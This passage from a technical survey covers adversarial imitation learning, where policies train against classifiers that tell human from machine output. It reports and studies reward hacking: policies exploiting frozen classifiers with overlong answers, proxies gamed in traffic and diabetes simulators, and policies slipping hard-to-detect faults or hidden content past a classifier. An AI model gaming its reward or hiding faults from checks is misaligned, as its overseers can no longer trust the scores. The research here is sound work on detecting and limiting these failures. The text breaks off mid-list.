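Suppose a different classifier uses an irrelevant cue to give every demonstration 0.99 and every attempt 0.01. The formula estimates its loss as −2.29, although the actual loss can't be negative. Without a safeguard, training would favor this result. Xu and Denil therefore set a limit at or slightly below zero, and when the estimate falls below it, they update the classifier in the opposite direction.

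They tested the method with demonstrations from trained policies rather than people, using 50 recordings each for a walking task and a lifting task, and 200 for stacking. Every method came close to the demonstrator at walking. On lifting, where the classifier worked from images, their method learned faster than ordinary adversarial imitation and nearly matched the demonstrator. On stacking, it did much better than the ordinary method but didn't fully solve the task. As training on the lifting task went on, the ordinary classifier rejected more and more new demonstrations, while theirs still accepted all of them. Their method also outperformed the ordinary one when the irrelevant objects were cubes in the demonstrations and longer blocks in training, even though the policy's successes then looked different from the demonstrations.

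The main weakness is that someone has to choose η. A value of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. Lower values made the classifier label everything a failure, and higher values made it label everything a success. The right value should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. On the two tasks with robot arms, their policies eventually got worse.

### Near-perfect separation

A classifier that uses real differences can also produce a flat reward if it separates the two sources too well. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, trained a policy to make a simulated humanoid walk by adversarial imitation of 74 motion clips. They paused its training after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained the classifier to separate the policy's motions from the clips. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in at most 75 iterations,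 and its scores for the policy's motions fell to zero. If those scores are the reward, all of the policy's motions earn the same, so it can't learn which are better.

Diwan and colleagues explain this with a theorem that Arjovsky and Bottou proved in 2017 for adversarial networks. Each set of motions fills only a thin slice of the space of possible motions. Two such slices are unlikely to line up exactly, so some boundary separates them perfectly. The classifier's score is constant on either side of that boundary.

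The experiment shows that a low measured advantage can be misleading. In normal training the classifier takes only a few steps between policy updates and may seem barely able to tell the sources apart, even though a little more training would let it separate them completely. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier used irrelevant cues, because there was at least one real difference to find. By the end of training, adversarial policies walked at an average of 1.87 metres per second, compared with 1.31 in the clips.

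Adversarial imitation often works anyway, and Diwan and colleagues call the reason an open question. They suggest that the policy's constantly changing behaviour may keep the classifier from settling on a perfect boundary. Their own method learns its reward from the recordings alone, before the policy starts training. It adds noise to the recorded motions, uses the result to learn how close any motion is to the recordings, and keeps that measure fixed as the reward. The results were mixed. For walking, the average speed was closer to the clips than with adversarial imitation, at 1.25 metres per second, and the average error in the body's pose was the same. For a "mummy walk" with a single clip, the pose error was larger, at 0.66 metres against 0.41.

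### Limiting the classifier's information

An obvious way to discourage the classifier from using irrelevant cues is to restrict its input or capacity. Xu and Denil cite earlier methods that force it to compress its input or that limit the size of its network. Żołna and colleagues similarly put a very small classifier on top of a network with fixed random weights. With early stopping, this beat copying on the task with extra blocks but scored lower than their main method, and the classifier still picked up irrelevant cues.

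General limits of this kind restrict useful and useless information alike. To judge whether the arm has lifted the red block, the classifier must be able to locate blocks in an image, which also lets it memorise where the irrelevant ones are. A strict limit can make the problem worse, because describing brightness takes less information than describing a good grasp.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead treats the training data as coming from several settings and favours cues whose relation to the labels is the same in all of them. This method can still favour an irrelevant cue if it is present in every setting. For example, if people made all their recordings in one bright room, brightness would distinguish their recordings from the machine's in every comparison.

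A feature map is more direct because the trainer chooses the classifier's inputs. The classifier in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* receives eight numbers for each answer: another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's mix of topics, and its length. It combines them with a simple formula, so a trainer can see which properties raise the reward. Damani and colleagues found that training was more stable when a classifier compared summaries of stories instead of the full stories.

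The drawback of using a feature map is that two actions with the same features always get the same score, even if people often take one and never take the other. Suppose the map for bug fixes keeps only the number of changed lines and the number of comments. One fix corrects a comparison, and another deletes a password check. Both change one line and have no comments, so they get the same reward. If the reference model makes the correct fix 99 times as often as the dangerous one, training on the classifier's reward with a KL penalty leaves that ratio at 99 to 1. This is true even if nobody in the demonstrations ever deleted a password check.

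The removed property is at greater risk if the trainer adds a second reward, for example for speed, because deleting the check may make the program slightly faster. With a penalty of strength β, an extra reward of 5β for the faster program multiplies its odds by about 148. The policy would then choose the dangerous fix about 60% of the time when choosing between the two, and the classifier's reward would not counteract this.

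With a feature map, the guarantee of equal performance covers only utilities that depend on the chosen features. Choosing the features therefore requires some of the knowledge about the goal that the classifier was supposed to replace. Length, for example, is irrelevant to the quality of many stories but matters to a reader who asked for a short answer.

### Machine text on both sides

Style can reveal the source of a text as easily as lighting reveals the source of a video. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by counting the policy's reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's reasoning on the same question. Both classes then contain text from the policy, so recognising its style is no longer enough to separate them.

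Fanconi and colleagues also add damaged copies of the expert's reasoning to the negative examples. For arithmetic problems, they flip signs, alter numbers or swap the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and general academic questions, another language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. As a result, the expert's style appears in both the positive and negative examples.

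They tested the effect of these changes by training a small language model on school mathematics problems.

| Examples for the classifier | Problems solved | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by source alone | 31% | 0.18 |
| With matching answers as positives | 56% | 0.47 |
| With damaged expert reasoning as well | 56–58% | 0.54 |

With the full set of damaged examples, the reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The damaged examples hardly changed the number of problems solved. They helped more with choosing among several answers to the same problem, where the gain from picking the highest-scoring answer rose from 8 to 18 percentage points.

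Across three models and three question sets, the full method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. That count uses the best of three reward designs in each case, which favours the method. The designs differed in how often the classifier scored the reasoning, and a single score at the end usually worked best. On the school mathematics problems, one model solved 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 86% with the single score, but only 38% when the classifier scored every token. It solved 89% when trained with a reward for correct answers.

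These results are good evidence that labels based only on source encourage the classifier to learn style, but weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check. In school mathematics, the expert's final answer is normally correct, so testing whether an answer matches it is close to checking correctness. Essays and advice have no short final answer to compare.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward falls at the point where reasoning goes wrong. They changed one number or operator in correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the reward. For the best model, the largest drop was within one token of the mistake 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. But the classifier had trained on the same kinds of changes, so this is a fairly easy test of whether it can recognise mistakes in general.

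### Changes that are hard to detect

Even with irrelevant cues removed, the classifier can miss differences that matter. Christiano has remarked that making an important change to a distribution takes less computation than detecting one. Someone making a change needs to choose only one, while a classifier must consider every change that might matter.

Suppose a policy writes software for booking hospital appointments, and its programs work correctly except for bookings on one date in the next 100 years. The policy only has to pick that date to introduce the fault. A classifier that runs the programs to look for such faults would have to check whether they depend on the date, and may have to try more than 36,000 dates to find this one. More generally, a policy may hide content in its output that the classifier can't find.

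A change that the classifier misses doesn't affect the reward of a policy trained only against that classifier. Training therefore doesn't encourage the change, but a harmful difference that arises by accident can persist. The risk increases if the trainer also rewards something else and the undetected change raises that second reward.

### A policy that covers few outcomes

A classifier of limited size can also accept a policy that produces only a tiny fraction of what people produce. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that are neural networks with p parameters. They proved that a sample estimates the distinguishing advantage to within ε if its size is at least proportional to p/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

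This helps a trainer who wants to measure the advantage, but it also means that a policy that only repeats the sample passes every test, because a sample of that size gives nearly the same average on each test as the full range of human behaviour. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarises the result as a network with p parameters being unable to distinguish a distribution from one with only about p/ε² possible outcomes. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before constants and logarithms, which is small compared with the number of possible texts of even one paragraph.

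For example, suppose there are a million tests and a policy picks at random from 100,000 human answers to one prompt. By the earlier formula for sampling error, the policy's distinguishing advantage is at most about 0.009, with 95% confidence.

If the utility of each answer is one of the tests, the guarantee still holds, and the repeated answers are about as good on average as new human ones. But repetition is a loss when people value variety. A teacher who uses the policy to write exercises may be satisfied with each one but will eventually see repeats. A utility or classifier that evaluates one action at a time can't account for repeats. A classifier that compared whole batches could do better, since about 370 answers drawn from a pool of 100,000 have an even chance of containing a repeat.

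A much larger class of tests could detect the repetition, but it could also memorise the recordings and reject a perfect policy. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the choice of tests as a balance between missing real differences and memorising the data.

The dilemma is less severe if the trainer can fit the tests to the policy. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, 2018) shows that classifiers designed for a particular class of generators can in principle detect missing outcomes without an impractical number of samples. This does not guarantee that a standard classifier chosen for convenience will do the same.

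### Scoring the demonstrator's actual answer

In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, compares adversarial imitation with a method she calls retrodiction, which trains an imitator without using a classifier to find the differences. Retrodiction scores the policy by the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the answer a person wrote, as supervised fine-tuning does.

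Retrodiction penalises a policy for differences that no classifier can detect. If a policy puts half its probability on subtly altered answers that no person would write, its average score is at least 0.69 lower than if it had spread all its probability over the human answers in the same proportions. The policy that repeats 100,000 recorded answers gives any new human answer a probability of zero, and so a score of minus infinity.

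Taylor finds that adversarial imitation has two advantages over retrodiction. The first is that the trainer can tell when the policy is failing. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the policy can't. A classifier can check a solution even if it couldn't have found one, so it can easily identify the policy's answers. With retrodiction, a low score could mean either that the policy is poor or that people's answers vary too much to predict.

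The other advantage is computational, because if some efficient program imitates the person well, the policy can get a good adversarial score by doing what that program does. Retrodiction has no similar guarantee, since producing an answer can be much easier than calculating its probability. For example, a model that reasons before it answers might reach the same answer by a huge number of routes, and the answer's probability is an average over all of them.

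Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, got around this difficulty by averaging the logarithm of the answer's probability over sampled lines of reasoning. This average is a lower limit on the logarithm they wanted. They trained a small language model to raise this average when predicting the next line in everyday conversations. They compared this with training on rewards from a second language model, which scored how well each reply matched the real one in meaning and information.

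| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's rewards rose throughout training while the replies became long and over-accommodating. The human preferences are a more independent measure than log-probability, which two of the methods directly optimise. They come from only two people and 100 conversations, so the gap between fine-tuning and the reasoning method could easily be chance, but the judge's reward clearly failed. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge that never trained on the policy's replies, so their experiment supports scoring real answers rather than using a fixed judge's reward, but it doesn't compare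 retrodiction with a refitted human-or-machine classifier.

### Rare disasters

Both methods are weak when a policy's only fault is a rare disaster. Suppose each of the policy's actions has a 0.0001 probability of causing a disaster with a loss of 10,000, and the demonstrator never causes one. The policy's expected loss is 1 per action, the same as if every action lost 1. Even a test that detects the disaster perfectly has an advantage of only 0.0001, so it identifies the source correctly 50.005% of the time.

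The fault lowers the average retrodiction score by only 0.0001, because a policy that otherwise matches the demonstrator still gives each human answer 99.99% of the probability it should.

The trainer needs about 10,000 samples from the policy to expect a single disaster. Even then, there is a 37% chance of not finding one, and it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the classifier learned to recognise the disaster and lowered its score from 0.5 to 0, the average loss would fall by only 0.00007, so small improvements on common actions have much more influence on training.

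The trainer can sample the policy more often, but demonstrations are limited. A thousand demonstrations without a disaster are poor evidence that the demonstrator never causes one. A demonstrator who caused a disaster once in every 10,000 actions would produce such a record 90% of the time. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the trainer would need about 30,000 demonstrations without a disaster.

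Sampling situations where a disaster is likely is more efficient. Suppose all disasters occur in 0.1% of situations, and the policy causes a disaster in 10% of those. Ten samples from them would then contain one disaster on average. But to find such situations, the trainer needs some idea of what could go wrong, and the classifier's average score doesn't provide one.

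## What happens when a policy is optimised against the classifier

Irrelevant cues and undetected faults can spoil a classifier before any policy trains on its scores. Training on the scores creates another problem because it changes the policy, while the scores still describe how the demonstrator differed from an earlier version. The trainer can leave the classifier unchanged (a frozen classifier) or keep retraining it on the policy's latest actions (a refitted classifier).

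### Why a frozen classifier fails

Even a perfect frozen classifier is a good guide only for a limited distance. Its log-odds for an action are log p_H(a) − log p_A(a), where p_A is the policy whose actions the trainer used to fit it. Suppose the log-odds are the reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from p_A. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

p_A(a) · (p_H(a)/p_A(a))^(1/β).

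If β is 1, p_A cancels and the policy matches the demonstrator exactly. With a weaker penalty, it overshoots. In the bug-fix example, people left debugging output in 10% of their fixes, and the policy did so in 5% before training. If we treat all other fixes as one kind, training raises the policy's rate to 10% if β is 1, to 99% if β is 0.1, and to 100% without a penalty. The same overshooting produced the always-mistaken policy in the three-replies example.

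A real classifier also has to extrapolate to actions outside its training data. Suppose the policy's answers and the human ones are all between 200 and 800 words long, and the human ones are slightly longer on average. The classifier can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher. If it keeps doing so beyond 800 words, a 3,000-word answer gets the highest score, and training pushes the policy towards answers of that length. A refitted classifier would soon score them low, because only the machine writes them.

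### The same problem with human comparisons

The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models trained on comparisons between answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a language model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track the "true" score while they optimised a smaller model's score. They optimised it either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one that the smaller model scored highest.

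The true score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the true score's gain:

- best of n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Under the first formula, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score. A KL penalty only made training settle sooner at a point on the same curve, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

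Part of the gap between the two scores comes from noise. If the proxy is the true utility plus independent noise, and the utility and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and give length as an example.

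More data makes a reward model reliable over a longer distance, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the utilities of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence from the initial policy and M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 40%. The amount of drift a trainer allows should therefore grow in line with log M. Less drift leaves possible gains unused, and more risks over-optimising the proxy.

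The formula was tested with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true score that selection could reach followed √log M closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The tests did not include human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning. The formula applies only by analogy to human-or-machine classifiers, because their labels record whether a human or a machine wrote an answer, not which answer is better.

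A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always scores too high by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring of many answers does no harm. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

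### When a proxy stays a good guide

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this condition into a bound in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true utility over the actions of some base policy, such as the policy before training. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true utility lower than under the base policy.

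One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. Policies trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so the motorway traffic moved freely but the cars on the slip roads never arrived.

Let ΔU be the change in true utility from the base policy and ΔR the change in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation. They prove that

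ΔU ≥ (1/r) · (ΔR − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The χ² divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It equals the average ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, taken over actions sampled from the new policy, minus 1. A policy that makes rare actions common therefore needs a very large gain in the proxy before the bound guarantees any improvement.

The scores in the table below come from a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which the third answer is rare. The exact probabilities are invented.

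| Answer | True utility | Proxy score | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.62 | 50% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1% |

The proxy gives the worst answer the highest score, even though its correlation with utility is 0.94. A policy that always gives that answer raises the proxy by 1.3 standard deviations, with a χ² of 99. The bound allows true utility to fall by up to 2.4 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 2.3. A policy that always gives the first answer raises the proxy by only 1.0 standard deviation, but its χ² is 1, so the bound guarantees that true utility rises by at least 0.67. It actually rises by 0.99.

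The KL divergences of these two policies are 4.6 and 0.69, a much smaller contrast than the 99 to 1 under χ², which is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² instead. For tasks with many steps, they also recommend comparing how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action, not only how they act in a given situation. In one simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

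They measure that difference with a classifier in the style of Ho and Ermon, which they keep retraining to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The table gives the true reward in three of their five environments. Higher is better, and the first two rows are in thousands.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
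| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

A language model's answer counts as a single action, so the distinction between actions and situations disappears in the last row. In that row, the choice between the two penalties matters much less than whether there is a penalty at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, so these results show what the best penalty can achieve. A trainer who never observes the true utility can't choose the strength this way or calculate r for the bound. The bound still explains why a frozen classifier that seems accurate on the old policy's actions may be useless after training.

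### Two comparisons of frozen and refitted classifiers

One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit using their formula for reinforcement learning. If a trainer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model at each, the final true score rises by b·d·log k. Ten stages would add 2.3·b·d, and a hundred would add 4.6·b·d. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same throughout. Under the formula, retraining also does not reduce losses from noise, which are part of a.

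New reward models of that kind need new human judgements, whereas refitting a human-or-machine classifier takes only new samples from the policy.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares frozen and refitted classifiers, using GPT-5 Chat, a commercial language model, as the demonstrator. For the frozen version, a smaller model first learned to copy GPT-5 Chat's answers. A pairwise classifier then trained for two passes through the data to tell the two models' answers apart, and stayed fixed while the smaller model trained on its scores. After about 300 steps, the smaller model was exploiting the classifier with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GPT-5 Chat's own answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. The paper reports no such collapse in a run of about 2,400 steps with a refitted classifier.

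Answers still got longer with the refitted classifier. On the main test set, three Qwen2.5 students averaged 414 to 439 tokens, about a quarter to a third more than GPT-5 Chat. They had averaged 322 to 345 before training, and 318 to 320 when trained only to imitate. The paper explains that the students tend to keep their original answer lengths, which is true on some of the other test sets but not on this one.

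Length is also a weak test because of how the paper selected its final models. From each run, it took the saved version that a language-model judge scored highest among those with an "acceptable" answer length. That rule would have removed the worst cases of length hacking from the main results. The collapse of the frozen version is still clear because it appears during training.

### Length as a shortcut

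The second comparison, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, lets readers see what the policy exploited, because the classifier's coefficients are readable and answer length is one of its eight features. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, 4,000 answers for either adults or children, and each audience had a separate classifier. A model with 3 billion parameters was first fine-tuned on these answers, then trained against a classifier that was either frozen or refitted.

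The frozen classifiers had positive coefficients on length. With length ℓ in units of 2,048 tokens, the log-odds that an answer was the expert's included 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² for adults and 3.75ℓ + 0.88ℓ² for children. The policy's answers grew from a mean of 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50, while the expert answers averaged 532. That growth multiplies the adult classifier's odds by about ten, before counting terms that combine length with other features. With refitting, the policy's mean went from 553 to 648.

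The paper also reports AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen expert answer higher than a randomly chosen policy answer. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. With the frozen classifiers, AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's answer scored higher than the expert's in about 92% of pairs.

An AUC that low means the policy's answers are easy to tell from the experts'. Suppose we replace each answer's score with the share of the policy's answers that score lower. The new scores average 0.5 for the policy and 0.076 for the experts, so the distinguishing advantage is at least 0.42. The frozen classifier's scores were evidence that the policy had stopped imitating the experts, but training rewarded the policy for them. When the classifier was refitted, the AUC ended near 0.54.

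A language model then judged the answers against those of the original model before any fine-tuning. It judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its two verdicts differed.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
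| Original | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the time, so training against the frozen classifier with length undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with refitting beat the one trained without it 84.2% of the time.

When length was removed from the classifier's features, refitting made little difference. The remaining features, such as the helpfulness score, are probably harder to push to extremes than length is. A trainer who knows which feature can be exploited can therefore remove it and keep the classifier frozen. Refitting is more useful when the trainer doesn't know this in advance, or when the feature is too important to remove.

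The length problem also occurred only when training began from the fine-tuned model. When training began from the original model, answer lengths stayed close to the experts' with either kind of classifier, and the direct comparison between the two policies was inconclusive, at 53.4%. The problem may have been limited to the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning had already removed most of the real differences between its answers and the experts'. At the start, the classifier's AUC was 0.83 for the original model and 0.52 for the fine-tuned one. A classifier fitted to such small differences may have largely accidental coefficients, and nothing corrects them if the classifier stays frozen.

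The difference in length is too large to be a quirk of the judge, but the win rates depend on a single judge that may favour certain styles. The demonstrations also came from a model rather than from people. Half of the refitted classifier's training weight stayed on the initial data, so the comparison doesn't show how well refitting on the latest policy alone would have worked.

### Cycles and noisy rewards

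Refitting the classifier can make the policy cycle, like the policy whose comments kept disappearing and coming back, even if the classifier is perfect in every round. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The demonstrator gives A 80% of the time, and the policy initially gives it 20% of the time. In each round, the trainer refits the classifier, then finds the policy that maximises the classifier's expected log-odds minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

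If the penalty's strength β is 1, the policy matches the demonstrator after one round. If β is 0.5, the policy overshoots to 98% A. The refitted classifier then favours B, and the next round returns the policy to exactly 20% A, where the cycle starts again. If β is 2, the remaining error in the log-odds halves every round. Ho and Ermon limited the size of each policy step because of noisy gradients, but doing so therefore also helps to prevent cycles.

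Christiano's remedy is to train the classifier against all the earlier policies, so it compares the demonstrator with a mixture of them. The guarantee then applies to that mixture, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and not necessarily to the latest policy.

Real classifiers are imperfect, and training them together with the policy can hinder both. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this outside imitation, for example in a system that recognises a digit by moving a small window over an image. The policy's reward depends on how confidently a classifier identifies the digit from what the window has shown. Early in training, the classifier gives noisy rewards and the policy collects uninformative views for the classifier to learn from. When the rewards came from an already trained classifier instead, the policy learned faster and the system became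 more accurate.

That fixed classifier worked because a digit's identity doesn't depend on the policy, whereas the difference between a demonstrator and a policy does. Their other remedy, replacing the logarithm in the reward with a clipped linear function, transfers more easily. It reduces the effect of errors at low probabilities. If the classifier outputs 0.01 when the correct probability is 0.02, the logarithm is off by 0.69 but the probability by only 0.01.

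The distillation experiments with GPT-5 Chat also depended on the student and classifier starting out evenly matched. One student scored 50.8 with the full method, where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Without early training for the classifier, the student scored 49.0, slightly less than the 49.2 it reached by copying. Without its own early fine-tuning, it scored 49.7, which the paper attributes to the classifier recognising the student too easily. Making the classifier larger than the student didn't help.

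### Forgetting old faults

A classifier that trains only on the latest answers can lose its ability to detect the faults in earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a prompt with three kinds of answer: a correct one, an invented one and an unhelpful refusal. If the policy starts by inventing answers and training moves it towards refusals, the classifier's new examples are nearly all refusals and give it little further evidence against invented answers. Its score for invented answers can then drift upwards, and the policy may start producing them again.

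The paper's remedy is to replay old answers to the classifier. Half of each classifier batch comes from the current policy and half from a pool of 4,096 comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from a recent version of the policy. The policy learns only from its new answers, so the old ones affect it only through the classifier. The old comparisons replace new ones instead of adding to them, so the amount of classifier training stays the same.

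In the example with answers A and B, a classifier trained on the current policy alone scores A above B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77.

Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of A and B. The classifier's machine examples are then 35% A and 65% B, and the difference becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01.

A is still the better answer, but the reward depends less on how much the policy currently underproduces it. With only two kinds of answer, this would make almost no difference to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives the same weights whether the reward gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Replay matters when there are more kinds of answer, because it changes some gaps more than others and can change their order.

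Replay makes the reward partly out of date. Suppose the policy has reached 80% A and matches the demonstrator, but the pool still contains answers from when it gave A 20% of the time. The machine examples are then half A and half B, so the classifier still scores A higher by 1.39 and pushes the policy past its target. The paper proves that replay makes the reward more accurate on average if it reduces the variance of the classifier's estimates by more than the square of this bias, but it doesn't show that this condition holds in practice. A small pool limits the bias, since 4,096 comparisons cover only about the last 16 steps, but the classifier can still forget a fault that has been absent for longer.

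The experiments used two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four sets of prompts and three language-model judges. Replay did better than training on current answers alone in all 24 combinations, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. This consistency is encouraging, but the 24 results share prompts and answers, and each student had only three training runs per method.

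For one run, the paper also reports the classifier's accuracy, measured as how often it scored the teacher's answer above the policy's latest one. Accuracy fell below 50% at one of 748 updates with replay and at six without it, and its standard deviation across updates was 0.068 with replay and 0.087 without. This is consistent with replay making the classifier steadier, but the two policies also differed, so the change may not be due to the classifier alone.

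### A signal that fades

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, any differences that remain between a refitted classifier's scores are errors, and GRPO can turn them into full-sized updates. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 receive the same weights as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The policy can therefore keep changing after it matches the demonstrator, unless the trainer stops or shrinks the updates.

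How soon this happens depends on the classifier's input. In the replay experiments, the classifier read whole answers, and its average accuracy was about 90% with or without replay. Some of that accuracy may come from memorising the teacher's answers, but the policy was probably still far from matching the teacher perfectly. When the policy had been fine-tuned, the classifier with eight features was barely better than chance from the start, with an AUC of 0.52.

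Training against that classifier nevertheless raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports that the distance between the policy's features and the experts' roughly tripled during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC stayed close to 0.5. The extra wins are therefore not evidence of better imitation. They may reflect better answers or a style that the judge prefers.

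## When the machine cannot do the task the way the human does

If people do something that the policy can't learn, a refitted classifier always has a difference to detect, so the guarantee of equal performance never applies. The policy may be able to do the task well in some other way, but its reward doesn't encourage that.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game. The agent should play as well as possible without doing anything a human player wouldn't, and the classifier has access to the score. People sometimes collect a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The classifier may learn that a player who collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule may end up with very few points, although it could have scored as well as people do. In the invented numbers below, the agent catches a star now and then if it tries to do nothing else.

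| | Human | Agent, normal play | Agent, chasing stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Games with a star | 40% | 0% | 2% |

When the agent plays normally, stars are the only difference between it and a person. Chasing stars lowers its score by 900 points a game and produces a star in one game out of 50, but training still favours chasing them because the rule depends only on stars.

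If the trainer refitted the classifier, it would detect the agent's low scores and push the agent back to normal play, where the missing stars would again identify it as the machine. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids this cycle by comparing the human with a mixture of earlier policies, but its result depends on the units used for the score. Suppose normal play and star-chasing are the only two policies. With the score in thousands of points, the mixture closest to the human's averages chases stars in about 1% of games. With the score in tens of thousands, it chases them in 94%. The right units depend on how much the player values stars and points, which the trainer doesn't know.

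### Why the closest imitation can be useless

The same problem arises with stacking blocks. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds on 95% of attempts. On the rest, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. The table compares two policies for the robot.

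| | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person on one attempt | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence from the person | 3.0 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (at most 1.39) | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Advantage of the best test | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The useless robot imitates the human better by three of these measures and ties on the fourth. Since the human never stacks slowly, an ideal classifier attributes every slow success to the robot, while a failure might be the human's. Christiano concludes that the right way to imitate the human is to stack the blocks successfully but slowly, even though the human never does this.

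A feature map that leaves out speed would solve this particular problem, because the slow robot would then match the person exactly. But the trainer would have to know that speed is unimportant. Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximising an inferred reward or a rater's score, but he also wanted to repair imitation without the risks of maximisation.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. The block-stacker would slow down, and the video-game player would ignore the stars. He sets this up as a game with three players, Hugh, Arthur and Eva.

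| Player | What the player does | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human (Hugh) | Always completes the task | Being mistaken for the machine |
| Policy (Arthur) | Attempts the task | Being mistaken for the human |
| Classifier (Eva) | Guesses who produced each attempt | Guessing correctly |

The policy receives no other information about the task. The human and the policy effectively play as a team against the classifier, but the human must not sacrifice performance on the task to help the team.

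1. The policy trains against the classifier until it stops improving.
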